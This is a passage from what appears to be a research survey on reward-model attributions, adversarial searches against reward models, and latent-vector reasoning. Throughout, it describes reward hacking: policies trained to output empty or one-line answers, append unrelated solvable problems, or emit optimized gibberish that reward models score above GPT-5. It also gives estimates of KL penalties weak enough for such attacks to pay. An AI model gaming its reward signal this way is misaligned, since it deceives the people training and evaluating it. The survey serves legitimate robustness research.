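The added term is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the two functions agree on all four possible texts. For the text (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1, 0) under $R_1$ and (0, 1) under $R_2$. Off-manifold Shapley values, which here use only the four texts, give (1, 0) under both functions.

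### From explanations to token rewards

An explanation can affect a policy if it determines how strongly training adjusts each token. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) writes the update for a group of responses as

$$u = \sum_i \sum_t c_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ of response $i$, and $c_{i,t}$ is that token's credit. Ordinary GRPO gives all tokens of a response the same credit. Attribution methods vary it from token to token, so the policy's training can depend on more than the scores of the responses it wrote.

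The effect on training depends on the explanation method. If the method scores only masked or shortened text, two reward models that agree on all text still produce the same training run, as in the earlier argument about text policies. But the run now also depends on the scores of texts the policy never writes. If the method uses gradients or points between token embeddings, as integrated gradients does, even reward models that agree on every text can train different policies.

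*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses masking to compute Shapley values for words. In its illustration, the response "I like apples" scores 2.1. Replacing each combination of words with "[MASK]" gives eight inputs, only one of which is the actual response. "[MASK] like apples" scores 1.7, for instance, and "I [MASK] [MASK]" scores 0.3. The Shapley values of the three words are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17.

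A softmax function then turns these values into positive shares that sum to one, and each word receives its share of the score, here 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. This discards the sign of each value, so when the total score is positive, even a word that lowered it receives a positive reward. The three functions in the earlier table differ only on answers that never occur in the data, yet the method would split the single point for the answer (1, 1) as 0.73 and 0.27 under the first function, 0.27 and 0.73 under the second, and 0.998 and 0.002 under the third.

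Koo and colleagues trained policies on two data sets with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another policy-gradient method. They compared Shapley values with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of randomly masked texts, and with the reward model's attention weights, which require no altered input. For the last row of the table, they also used an automatic search to decide how to weight the attributions. GPT-4 Turbo determined the win rates by comparing each policy with the model before reinforcement learning.

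| Source of token rewards | HH-RLHF: score | HH-RLHF: wins | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one score at the end) | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention weights | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| Shapley values | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| Shapley values and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |

Shapley values alone raised the win rate on one data set and lowered it on the other. The tuned combination did better on both, but part of the gain may come from the tuning, which selected weights by the policy's reward on held-out prompts. No experiment changed only the masking method.

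Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, leave blanks where words, phrases or sentences are missing and score what remains. They say that ideally the current policy would rewrite the missing parts, which would be an on-manifold method with the policy's own text as the data. They chose blanks as a practical approximation, which they acknowledge works only if the reward model can meaningfully score partial text.

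The method raised the average test score from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 for general instructions. These scores come from the same reward models used to train the policies, so the gains could also reflect reward hacking. With other language models as judges, the new policy beat the ordinary one in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions. Spreading the score evenly over all tokens had mixed effects, so the benefit seems to depend on which tokens get the credit.

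Off-manifold inputs are less of a problem when the parts of a text are easy to separate. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides a reward among several complete candidates, such as the items in a list of recommendations, and the list is still ordinary text when one item is removed.

### How a score for unwritten text can steer a policy

Koo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both prove that their token rewards leave the best policy unchanged. This is true in the sense that the token rewards for each response still add up to its usual score. But PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that a later choice can't change an earlier reward. Attributions break this assumption because they depend on the whole response.

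Suppose sentences A and B largely repeat each other, and an answer can contain either, both or neither. The reward model gives 5 points to A alone, 4 to B alone, 3 to both and 0 to a blank answer. For the answer that contains both, the Shapley values are 2 for A and 1 for B.

A policy that has just written A should stop and keep its 5 points. Under the method of Cao and colleagues, however, adding B earns a further reward of 1 and stopping earns nothing more. Adding B also cuts the reward for A from 5 to 2, but PPO doesn't count that loss against B. PPO therefore trains the policy to add B, which lowers the answer's total from 5 points to 3.

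If B alone had scored 1 point instead of 4, its Shapley value would have been −0.5, and PPO would have taught the policy to stop. So what the policy learns to do after writing A depends on the score of B with a blank in front of it, a text the policy may never write. Cao and colleagues can weaken this effect by mixing the Shapley rewards with the ordinary end-of-text score. In the example, the policy then learns to stop only if the Shapley rewards have more than two thirds of the weight.

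### Token rewards from gradients

Computing Shapley values takes many runs of the reward model, so other methods estimate the effect of removing a token from the gradient at the original response. Wu and colleagues, whose method treats the padding token as a neutral replacement, also tried other replacements. They trained a mathematical model with each and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

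| Replacement | Does it match a token? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Padding token | yes | 53.8% |
| Average of all token embeddings | almost certainly not | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | almost certainly not | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | yes | 50.3% |

Giving all tokens in a step the same reward resulted in 50.6%. Both artificial vectors did better, and the end-of-turn token did slightly worse, so whether the replacement is a real token doesn't predict success well. Wu and colleagues think neutrality matters more, because the end-of-turn token marks an answer as complete, which affects the reward model's score.

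They also suggest that artificial vectors make the estimate less reliable because these vectors lie outside the training data. But their formula, $\nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$, uses the same gradient for every replacement $e_\varnothing$, so the reward model's behaviour at the artificial vectors cannot explain the differences.

The estimate can be badly wrong even if both tokens are real. With the function $R_2$ above, replacing the first token of (1, 1) lowers the score by 1. The gradient there is −5, so the formula predicts that the score would rise by 5. Wu and colleagues use only the size of each estimate by default, and using the sign as well reduced accuracy to 52.6%. They suspect that an imbalance between positive and negative terms caused the drop, but unreliable signs would also reduce accuracy.

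Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply a similar formula to a language model that judges whether an answer meets a criterion. They multiply each token's embedding by the gradient, which amounts to using a zero vector as the replacement. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this raised the score on a medical benchmark from 39.5 under ordinary GRPO to 44.5. Using only the gradient's length gave 38.0 or 38.7, depending on how they measured length. They present the gradient-length results as an improvement over ordinary GRPO, but the table for that comparison lists the untrained model's score of 32.2 as the GRPO result. Compared with the correct figure of 39.5, gradient length alone did slightly worse on this benchmark, although it helped on two of the other three.

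Hu and colleagues tested several of these ideas on general instructions, with a reward model that scores whole responses. Wu and colleagues' method won 36.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, about the same as ordinary GRPO (37.4%). A method that scores each prefix of a response and uses the changes in score as rewards won only 13.2%, even though all its inputs are real text. Hu and colleagues' own method, which also accounts for how the policy's update would shift probability between tokens, won 49.6%. Shuffling its weights among the tokens of each response lowered its win rate to 32.6%.

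The gradient at a real response can therefore carry useful information about individual tokens, even though it describes changes towards embeddings that no text produces. None of these groups trained policies on two reward models that agree on ordinary answers but differ on masked or unrealizable inputs, so it is unknown how much such differences affect a policy.

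## Searches for vectors, strings and policies that raise the score

Several groups have searched for inputs that a reward model scores much higher than they deserve. Such a search can cover free vectors, sequences of real tokens, readable text or the text a policy learns to write. A reward model that withstands one kind of search can fail completely under another.

### One free vector and a hundred real tokens

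Tiwari and colleagues tested three process reward models for mathematics, two from Skywork (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one from the Qwen family (7 billion). Each model scores the steps of a solution between 0 and 1. The Skywork models estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so the researchers took the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score. The problems came from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The attacked solutions all contained faulty reasoning.

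The search with a free vector used only Skywork-1.5B. The researchers plot a substantial rise in the average score but don't state its size, and they report no test of the vector on other problems.

They then searched for real tokens, which users could enter. At each added position, this search keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary and gives the reward model a soft token weighted by those probabilities. A growing penalty on spread-out probabilities pushes each position towards a single token. The search therefore passes through embeddings that no text produces, but it should end at ones that text can produce.

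The researchers optimized the tokens on eight solutions to problems from 2024 and then added the same tokens to eight solutions to problems from 2025. The table gives the average scores.

| Tokens added | Skywork-1.5B: 2024 | Skywork-1.5B: 2025 | Skywork-7B: 2024 | Skywork-7B: 2025 | Qwen-7B: 2024 | Qwen-7B: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.305 | 0.287 | 0.320 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
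| 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 | 0.352 | 0.389 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

On Skywork-1.5B, adding one real token barely changed the score of the 2025 solutions, while adding 100 tripled it. The successful sequences consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore". Adding text doesn't raise the score by itself, since the 100-token search began at 0.11, below the 0.237 the solutions scored with nothing added.

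Skywork-7B was much more robust, which the researchers attribute to its size. The search may also have missed better tokens. The best single token it found gave the 2024 solutions a lower score than adding no token, and 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, even though a longer sequence gives the search more freedom.

Trying every token in the vocabulary avoids this uncertainty for a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten reward models that score whole answers. Their prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and they scored every token as the reply, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The same check for eight solutions on Skywork-1.5B, which has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, would take 1.2 million runs of a small model and would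 show how much one real token can raise the score.

Eight solutions are also a very small sample. With nothing added, Qwen-7B gave the 2024 solutions an average score of 0.658 and the 2025 solutions 0.287. This difference is larger than any effect in the table except that of 100 tokens on Skywork-1.5B.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured the size of the high-scoring region around each token sequence, reasoning that attackers can exploit a large region more easily. On Skywork-1.5B, the region around the 100 optimized tokens was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. But the score surface they map appears to be continuous, so most of it would consist of inputs that no text produces, and we can't infer from a region's size whether similar strings also score well. Qwen-7B had the largest region, even though its optimized tokens lowered the score.

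### A model that resisted tokens but not a policy

Qwen-7B was the most robust of the three in the token search. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the lowest step score protected it, because raising the score of one step lowered others. A simpler explanation is that the search could succeed only by raising the score of the wrong step, which stayed in the text. The researchers inserted the tokens between the question and the solution, because nothing written after a wrong step can undo its low score.

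A policy can avoid a low score by leaving out the wrong step. The researchers trained a small Qwen policy on the 2024 problems with GRPO, using only the process reward model's scores. With Qwen-7B as the reward model, the policy reached a perfect score of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to 0%. It had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect.

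Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw policies learn to answer with "Thank you." or with nothing. They attribute this to the process reward model scoring each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. A reward model that computes its score at the final end marker doesn't have this particular problem.

In most reinforcement learning, a policy maximizes the sum of its rewards. Cheng and colleagues found that training collapsed at about step 25 when those rewards were the scores of a process reward model. When they credited the policy with its lowest step score, reward hacking started only at step 270, but it still happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average accuracy of their main model on five benchmarks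 from 49.3% to 53.3%.

Researchers hoped that generative reward models, which write out their judgement in words, would not reward empty answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a different failure of such models. Without strict rules on the format of an answer, policies attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model gave full marks to the whole response, and the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps.

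### How much of the gain is style

The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Skywork-1.5B wrote long solutions instead of empty ones. Its score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters had little chance of solving such problems under any reward. The experiment therefore shows that the score can rise while accuracy stays low, but not how much a better reward model would have improved accuracy.

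To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The original policy scored 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, but the rephrased solutions scored only 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

They attribute this share to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much improvement in correct reasoning, because accuracy hardly changed. The calculation assumes that rephrasing doesn't lower an ordinary solution's score, and the researchers don't report scores for rephrased solutions from the original policy. If rephrasing lowered those scores by 0.02, the share attributed to style would be 38%.

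The figure of 0.02 comes from another part of the same work, which involved no search. The researchers edited existing solutions, or the questions that went with them, and recorded the average change in score:

| Edit | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
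| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Both models rightly ignored changes of wording, but Skywork-7B hardly reacted to a false assumption. For unrelated questions, the researchers write that Skywork reliably penalized the mismatch, with typical changes near −0.8, and that Qwen mostly missed it, but their averages suggest that Qwen penalized it more.

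Rephrasing lowered the score of an ordinary solution by 0.02 points and that of a trained policy's solution by 0.169. The comparison is imperfect because the larger Skywork model scored the ordinary solutions and the smaller one scored the policy's. Still, it suggests that the policy learned a kind of wording that the reward model is unusually sensitive to and that a test on ordinary solutions would not include.

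### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The token search by Tiwari and colleagues requires the reward model's gradient, but the method in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) needs only its scores. They used a policy and a reward model with different vocabularies, so the same token ID stood for different tokens in each. Passing the policy's token IDs to the reward model unchanged turned even a sensible answer into nonsense. They then used GRPO to train the policy to produce nonsense that scored higher.

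They attacked two reward models from Skywork that score whole answers, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. Each policy trained on 10,000 prompts for ten passes, with eight responses per prompt in each pass, so the reward model scored about 800,000 responses. The average score at the start of training was about −17 for the Llama model and −15 for the Qwen model. With the Llama model, the score rose slowly for 500 steps and then quickly. The table compares the average scores on 100 new prompts.

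| Response | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of 2,048 tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Answers from GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Trained gibberish | +33.64 | +16.86 |

The trained gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer 98% of the time on both reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, another version of the same work, the trained strings reached the +43.78 mentioned earlier.

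The gibberish that the Qwen model scored highly mixed Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and pieces of code. The Llama model's was mostly reserved tokens, spare vocabulary entries that don't appear in ordinary text. The experiment's design may have favoured these tokens, because the policy had a larger vocabulary than the reward model and the researchers replaced every token ID beyond the reward model's range with its last valid ID.

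These inputs consist entirely of real tokens, but whether text can produce them depends on how they reach the reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes decoding the tokens into text and tokenizing that text again before scoring, so anyone could produce the same input by pasting the string into a chat window. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* describes passing the token IDs directly, which allows sequences that no tokenizer would return. For example, if a tokenizer always stores "dolphin" as one token, no text produces the sequence "dol", "phin", even though both pieces are in the vocabulary. The higher score of +43.78 comes from the version that goes through text, so the attack doesn't depend on such sequences. But a training system that passes token IDs directly does allow its policy to submit them.

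The score also depended on length. Zhang and colleagues cut the trained responses short at intervals of 256 tokens. Below 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave low or negative scores. The Llama model gave about +7 at 1,792 tokens and over +30 at 2,048, the maximum length in training. The researchers conclude that some patterns work only at sufficient length. However, they always removed the end of the response, so the last 256 tokens may contain something the high score depends on. Removing the beginning instead would distinguish the two explanations.

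Other searches for high scores have found text closer to normal language. Christian and colleagues used gradients and a reward model of two billion parameters to search for longer replies to a question about the best thing ever. The highest-scoring reply they found, at +9.68, was a broken string of friendly phrases about authentic love and beautiful imperfections. The search for the lowest score found strings of code fragments, one of which scored −16.97. The kind of nonsense that scores highly therefore seems to depend on the reward model, the length of the reply and the search method.

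### What a KL penalty would change

The training objective in Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* includes a KL penalty of unstated strength, which didn't stop the attack. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) estimated the KL penalty a policy would incur for producing a strange string. They ran a gradient-based token search on Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model that scores whole responses. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses from Llama 2 Chat.

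Suppose a policy behaves like that chat model but gives the special string in a fraction α of cases. If the chat model's own probability of producing the string is q, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{q}$$

The logarithm of q was −1,339.7. Using the string 1% of the time therefore produces a KL divergence of 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It raises the average score by 0.01 × 1.90, or 0.019. The paper reports a gain of 0.026, which doesn't match its own figures. The string is worth using only if the penalty strength τ is below about 0.0014.

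The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed to stop the gibberish attack. The string had a negative log-probability of about 10 nats per token under Llama 2 Chat. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would total about 20,600 nats. A score of +43.78 is 26 points above the GPT-5 answers. That gain would exceed the penalty only if τ were below about 0.0013, which is low but not unrealistic, since Cheng and colleagues used 0.001. The true number of nats may also be much smaller, because the trained strings are repetitive and language models predict repetition easily.

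Tokens found by following gradients tend to be especially improbable. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) compares two searches for short suffixes that make a language model approve an answer it should reject. Perplexity is higher for text to which a language model assigns lower probability. Suffixes found with gradients had a perplexity between a million and 100 million, while suffixes sampled from the model's own predictions had a perplexity between 1 and 100. A policy might well write the sampled suffixes but would probably never produce the ones found with gradients.

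A KL penalty can also fail in principle. Suppose a policy raises the probability of all responses that score above some high value t to c/t. This adds about c points to the average score, at a cost of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

If high scores become exponentially rare under the reference policy, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the divergence doesn't vanish. If they become rare more slowly, the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. For example, if the reference policy reaches a score of t with probability 1/t², another policy can gain about 10 points at t = 1,000 with a divergence of less than 0.1 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if reward scores have such a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high score with an arbitrarily small divergence. When the reward model's errors cause the heavy tail, these policies may be no better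 than the reference policy.

They looked for heavy tails by sampling from two reward models. Most results were consistent with high scores being exponentially rare, although random strings gave an ambiguous result for Starling. Sampling is a weak test of extreme values, however. Random strings like those Zhang and colleagues used do not reveal that a score of +43.78 exists.

### Searching readable text

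Gibberish is easy to notice, and a developer who saw it would stop the training run. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* looks for failures in more normal writing with a method called Adv-RM. The adversarial policy starts as an ordinary chat model and receives the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

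Here $R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is another reward model and $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives ordinary responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below this average always earns less than one above it. The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12. Suppose λ is 10 and $T(x)$ is 0. A response that scores 1 under both models then earns 1 − 10 = −9, while one that scores 1 under $R_1$ and −2 under $R_2$ earns 1 + 20 = 21. The policy therefore learns to write responses that get high scores from $R_1$ and very low scores from $R_2$.

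An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial response higher than another response but a judge preferred the other response. The table shows how often this happened for three leading reward models. The last column is for a policy trained normally, but for three times the best number of steps.

| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Overlong ordinary training, judged by people |
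|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human judgements cover only about 50 pairs per method and target, but the advantage over ordinary training is large. The low figure from Llama 405B on the 70-billion-parameter target may mean that the adversarial responses also fooled the judge, a risk the researchers note.

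The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and the largest Nemotron model gave high scores to text without punctuation. The smaller Nemotron model still gave high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle, so some of what this search found was not fully readable. The attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

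Adv-RM can't find a response that both reward models overrate, but the two models need not be very different. In a test with a gold reward model, the researchers trained two reward models on the same data, changing only the random order of the examples. In at least 93% of cases, the search still found responses that one of them scored above average and the gold reward model scored far below normal.

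The researchers then retrained the reward model from scratch, without new human labels, adding about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response should beat an adversarial one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar.

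These gains are more in stability than in quality, since the best policy improved only a little in the test with the gold reward model. They are larger than any gains yet shown for training on perturbed embeddings, although no one has run both methods on the same test.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do not use a second reward model. At each step, their search takes the tokens that are most likely under a well-behaved policy and picks the one that lowers the score. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. To find bad responses that it overrates, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and pick tokens that raise the score. They then retrained on the failures found for 5% of the training pairs, which made their reward models more robust to changes such as misspelling and repetition. Both searches test only inputs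 that text can produce, so a text policy could in principle exploit any failure they find.

### The gap between vectors and strings

Of these experiments, only the one on Skywork-1.5B compares a free vector directly with real tokens. In that experiment, one vector was enough to raise the score substantially, but one token was not. The comparison doesn't establish that reward models are especially unreliable at points that no text produces.

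A free vector also offers far more choices than a token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits of information, and picking 100 tokens takes about 1,700. In Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, a single vector has 1,536 entries of 16 bits each, which allows up to 24,576 bits. A search with that much freedom should usually find a higher score, even if the reward model were just as reliable between token embeddings as at them. A fairer test would restrict the search to a fixed set of vectors, such as random vectors with the same norms as real token embeddings, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the best of these scored no higher than the best real token, the free vector's advantage would come only from having more choices.

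The two searches also differed in method. The vector could be adjusted freely along the gradient, while the token search had to choose one token per position and may have missed the best choice. We have no number for the vector's effect and no test on other problems, so we can't say how large the gap is.

For Skywork-1.5B, the gap mattered little, because 100 real tokens raised the score to 0.924. Strings and policies also defeated other reward models without any free vectors, so blocking inputs that no text produces would not have protected them. But no experiment shows whether a reward model that is vulnerable to a free vector is also more likely to be vulnerable to text. Tiwari and colleagues report the vector attack for only one of their three models, and guessing would be unsafe, since for Qwen-7B even a failed search over real tokens didn't predict what a policy would find.

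Comparing the directions in which the free vector and the 100 tokens move the hidden state at the head could show whether they exploit the same weakness. If the directions are similar, they probably do, and developers could use a quick search with free vectors as a warning of dangerous text. If the directions differ, the vector exploits a separate weakness that a text policy may never reach.

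## Policies that act in continuous vectors instead of text

Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Several recent methods replace some of that text with vectors that match no token. Such a policy can gain from scores on embeddings that no text produces only if the scorer takes those embeddings as input. Most of these methods score only the output text.

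### Adjusting hidden states and scoring text

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduce LatentSeek, which searches for a better answer to one problem at a time without changing the model's weights. The model first writes an ordinary answer. LatentSeek keeps the last-layer hidden states behind the first part of it, for example the first 20% of tokens, and updates each state $z_t$ by

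$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\, R(x)\, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi(x_t \mid z_t)$$

Here $x$ is the whole answer, $x_t$ its token at position $t$, $R(x)$ its score and η the step size. The model's output layer converts each new state to its most probable token, and the model continues writing from there. The same model then judges the finished text, prompted to check, for instance, whether the calculations are right. The search ends when the score passes a threshold or after about ten rounds.

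Scores range from −1 to 0, so a poor answer makes its own tokens less probable. Suppose a state gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Let" 0.4. A score of −1 lowers the probability of "So", but the text stays the same until "Let" becomes more probable than "So". The gradient in the formula is that of the policy's output layer, and the scorer contributes only a number. The earlier argument about text policies therefore applies to LatentSeek, which can't receive a bonus that exists only at embeddings no text produces.

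The choice of scorer made a large difference. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when the model had to answer in a fixed data format.

| What guides the search | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 65.2% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| A constant score of −1 | 60.2% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| A trained reward model | 61.2% | 76.8% | 64.8% |
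| The model's own judgement | 80.2% | 83.7% | 77.2% |

Qwen2-7B was less accurate when the search used the trained reward model than with no search. The reward model's scores may have risen as accuracy fell, but Li and colleagues don't report them. When the search used the language model's own judgement instead, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Li and colleagues attribute the levelling off to errors by the judge, which was right about 83% of the answers it saw.

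Replacing self-judgement with a perfect scorer, which compares the final answer with the correct one, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 80.2% to 90.2%, averaged over two answer formats. This shows how much a better scorer could add, but any search does well if it can keep trying until its answer matches the answer key.

The search can produce very odd text, such as a correct solution that began "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two andLet". This is still text, so a reward model that overrates it has the same weakness as one that overrates gibberish.

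### What later work found about LatentSeek

In *GradCuit*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on LatentSeek, criticize the way LatentSeek connects its vectors to the answer. Each hidden state affects the rest of the answer only through the token it is decoded into, so most of a change to the state is lost. The update to each state also uses only the probability of that state's own token, although later tokens may explain the score better.

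GradCuit inserts its vectors at a middle layer, between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the answer. Every later token can draw on them, so every token contributes to the update:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta \sum_t R(x)\, \nabla_{z_i} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z, c)$$

where $c$ is the prompt. These vectors never become tokens, but the scorer still judges the decoded answer.

GradCuit averaged 64.5% accuracy across five models, three benchmarks and two answer formats, compared with 60.8% for LatentSeek and 57.9% for an ordinary chain of thought. A majority vote among several ordinary answers, a simple method that uses only text, did better than LatentSeek, at 62.1%.

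GradCuit also works fairly well without guidance from the reward. On three of the models, moving its vectors in random directions gave 60.6%, while LatentSeek with reward guidance gave 60.3%. Across all five models, with answers in a box, ordinary reasoning reached 60.5%, and adding the fixed phrase whose hidden states GradCuit adjusts raised this to 62.0%. Changing those hidden states randomly gave 64.2%, and changing them with reward guidance gave 66.6%. Reward guidance accounts for 2.4 points of the 6.1-point gain over ordinary reasoning.

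LatentSeek's original gains also seem to depend on the test set-up. Li and colleagues report that LatentSeek raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K with boxed answers from 50.2% to 78.5%. Yu and colleagues measured 81.7% for the same model before any search and 82.6% after. Much of the original improvement may have come from repairing badly formatted or incomplete answers, though neither group tested this.

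### Scoring the vectors themselves

In Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO), the scorer does read vectors that match no token. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, append a few placeholder tokens to the prompt and treat their embeddings $H$ as adjustable. At each step, LTPO adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ, runs the model once and measures its confidence at the changed positions. It then updates

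$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\, R(H + \epsilon)\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

After at most 20 steps, the model reads the prompt with the optimized vectors and writes its answer as text.

The reward $R$ is the average, over the adjusted positions, of

$$C = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log P(v)$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ coming next and the sum covers the $k$ most probable tokens. Suppose $k$ is 2. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, $C$ is 0.69. If one has 0.98 and the runner-up 0.01, $C$ is 2.31. A dominant token gives a high score because the other tokens in the sum are so improbable.

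But the formula also rewards extreme uncertainty. If the model spread its probability evenly over Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens, $C$ would be 11.8, compared with the two scores of 4.781 and 6.375 in Ye and colleagues' worked example. Nothing suggests their search found such a flat distribution, but a stronger search could raise the score by making the model less certain.

The update is also very noisy. The reward is always positive, so every step moves $H$ in the direction of the noise just sampled, and a better score only makes the step larger. The direction is useful only when averaged over many draws, but LTPO uses one draw per step. Keeping the highest-scoring vectors from the whole search gave better answers than keeping the last ones. Much of LTPO's effect may therefore come from picking the best of several random tries.

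The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. ASDiv-Aug is another set of school word problems, MATH-500 has harder problems, and each AIME set has 30 competition problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ASDiv-Aug | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 76.9% | 48.6% | 79.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Placeholders, not optimized | 80.7% | 46.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| LTPO, same settings everywhere | 80.3% | 45.8% | 88.1% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
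| LTPO, settings chosen per benchmark | 81.3% | 49.0% | 89.7% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

Adding the placeholders changed the results more than optimizing them did. With the same settings on every benchmark, LTPO did slightly worse than unoptimized placeholders on the three larger benchmarks and solved one more problem in each AIME set. Choosing settings separately for each benchmark improved most results, but AIME has no separate training problems for choosing them.

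Ye and colleagues give an example in which a wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than the correct one. The problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer, 2220, had a score of 4.781. The search ended on 120, which is wrong because it contains a 1, with a score of 6.375.

This is the clearest case here of an optimizer being misled by scores on embeddings that no text produces. The vectors may not have caused the error, though, since language models are also confidently wrong when they read ordinary text. Comparing how well confidence predicts correct answers at real tokens and at optimized vectors would show whether the vectors are to blame. The scores were the language model's own confidence, so a reward model trained on preferences might behave differently.

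### Training a model to reason in soft tokens

A soft token averages token embeddings using the model's own probabilities:

$$s_t = \sum_i p_i e_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $e_i$ its embedding. If the model gives "dolphin" a probability of 0.6 and "shark" 0.4, its next input is 60% of one embedding plus 40% of the other. The idea is that the model can keep several possibilities open instead of committing to one word.

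Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, but this calculation gives the same soft token every time. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, therefore add Gaussian noise to each soft token, about a third as large as a typical token embedding. The log-probability of the noisy vector $\tilde s_t$ is then

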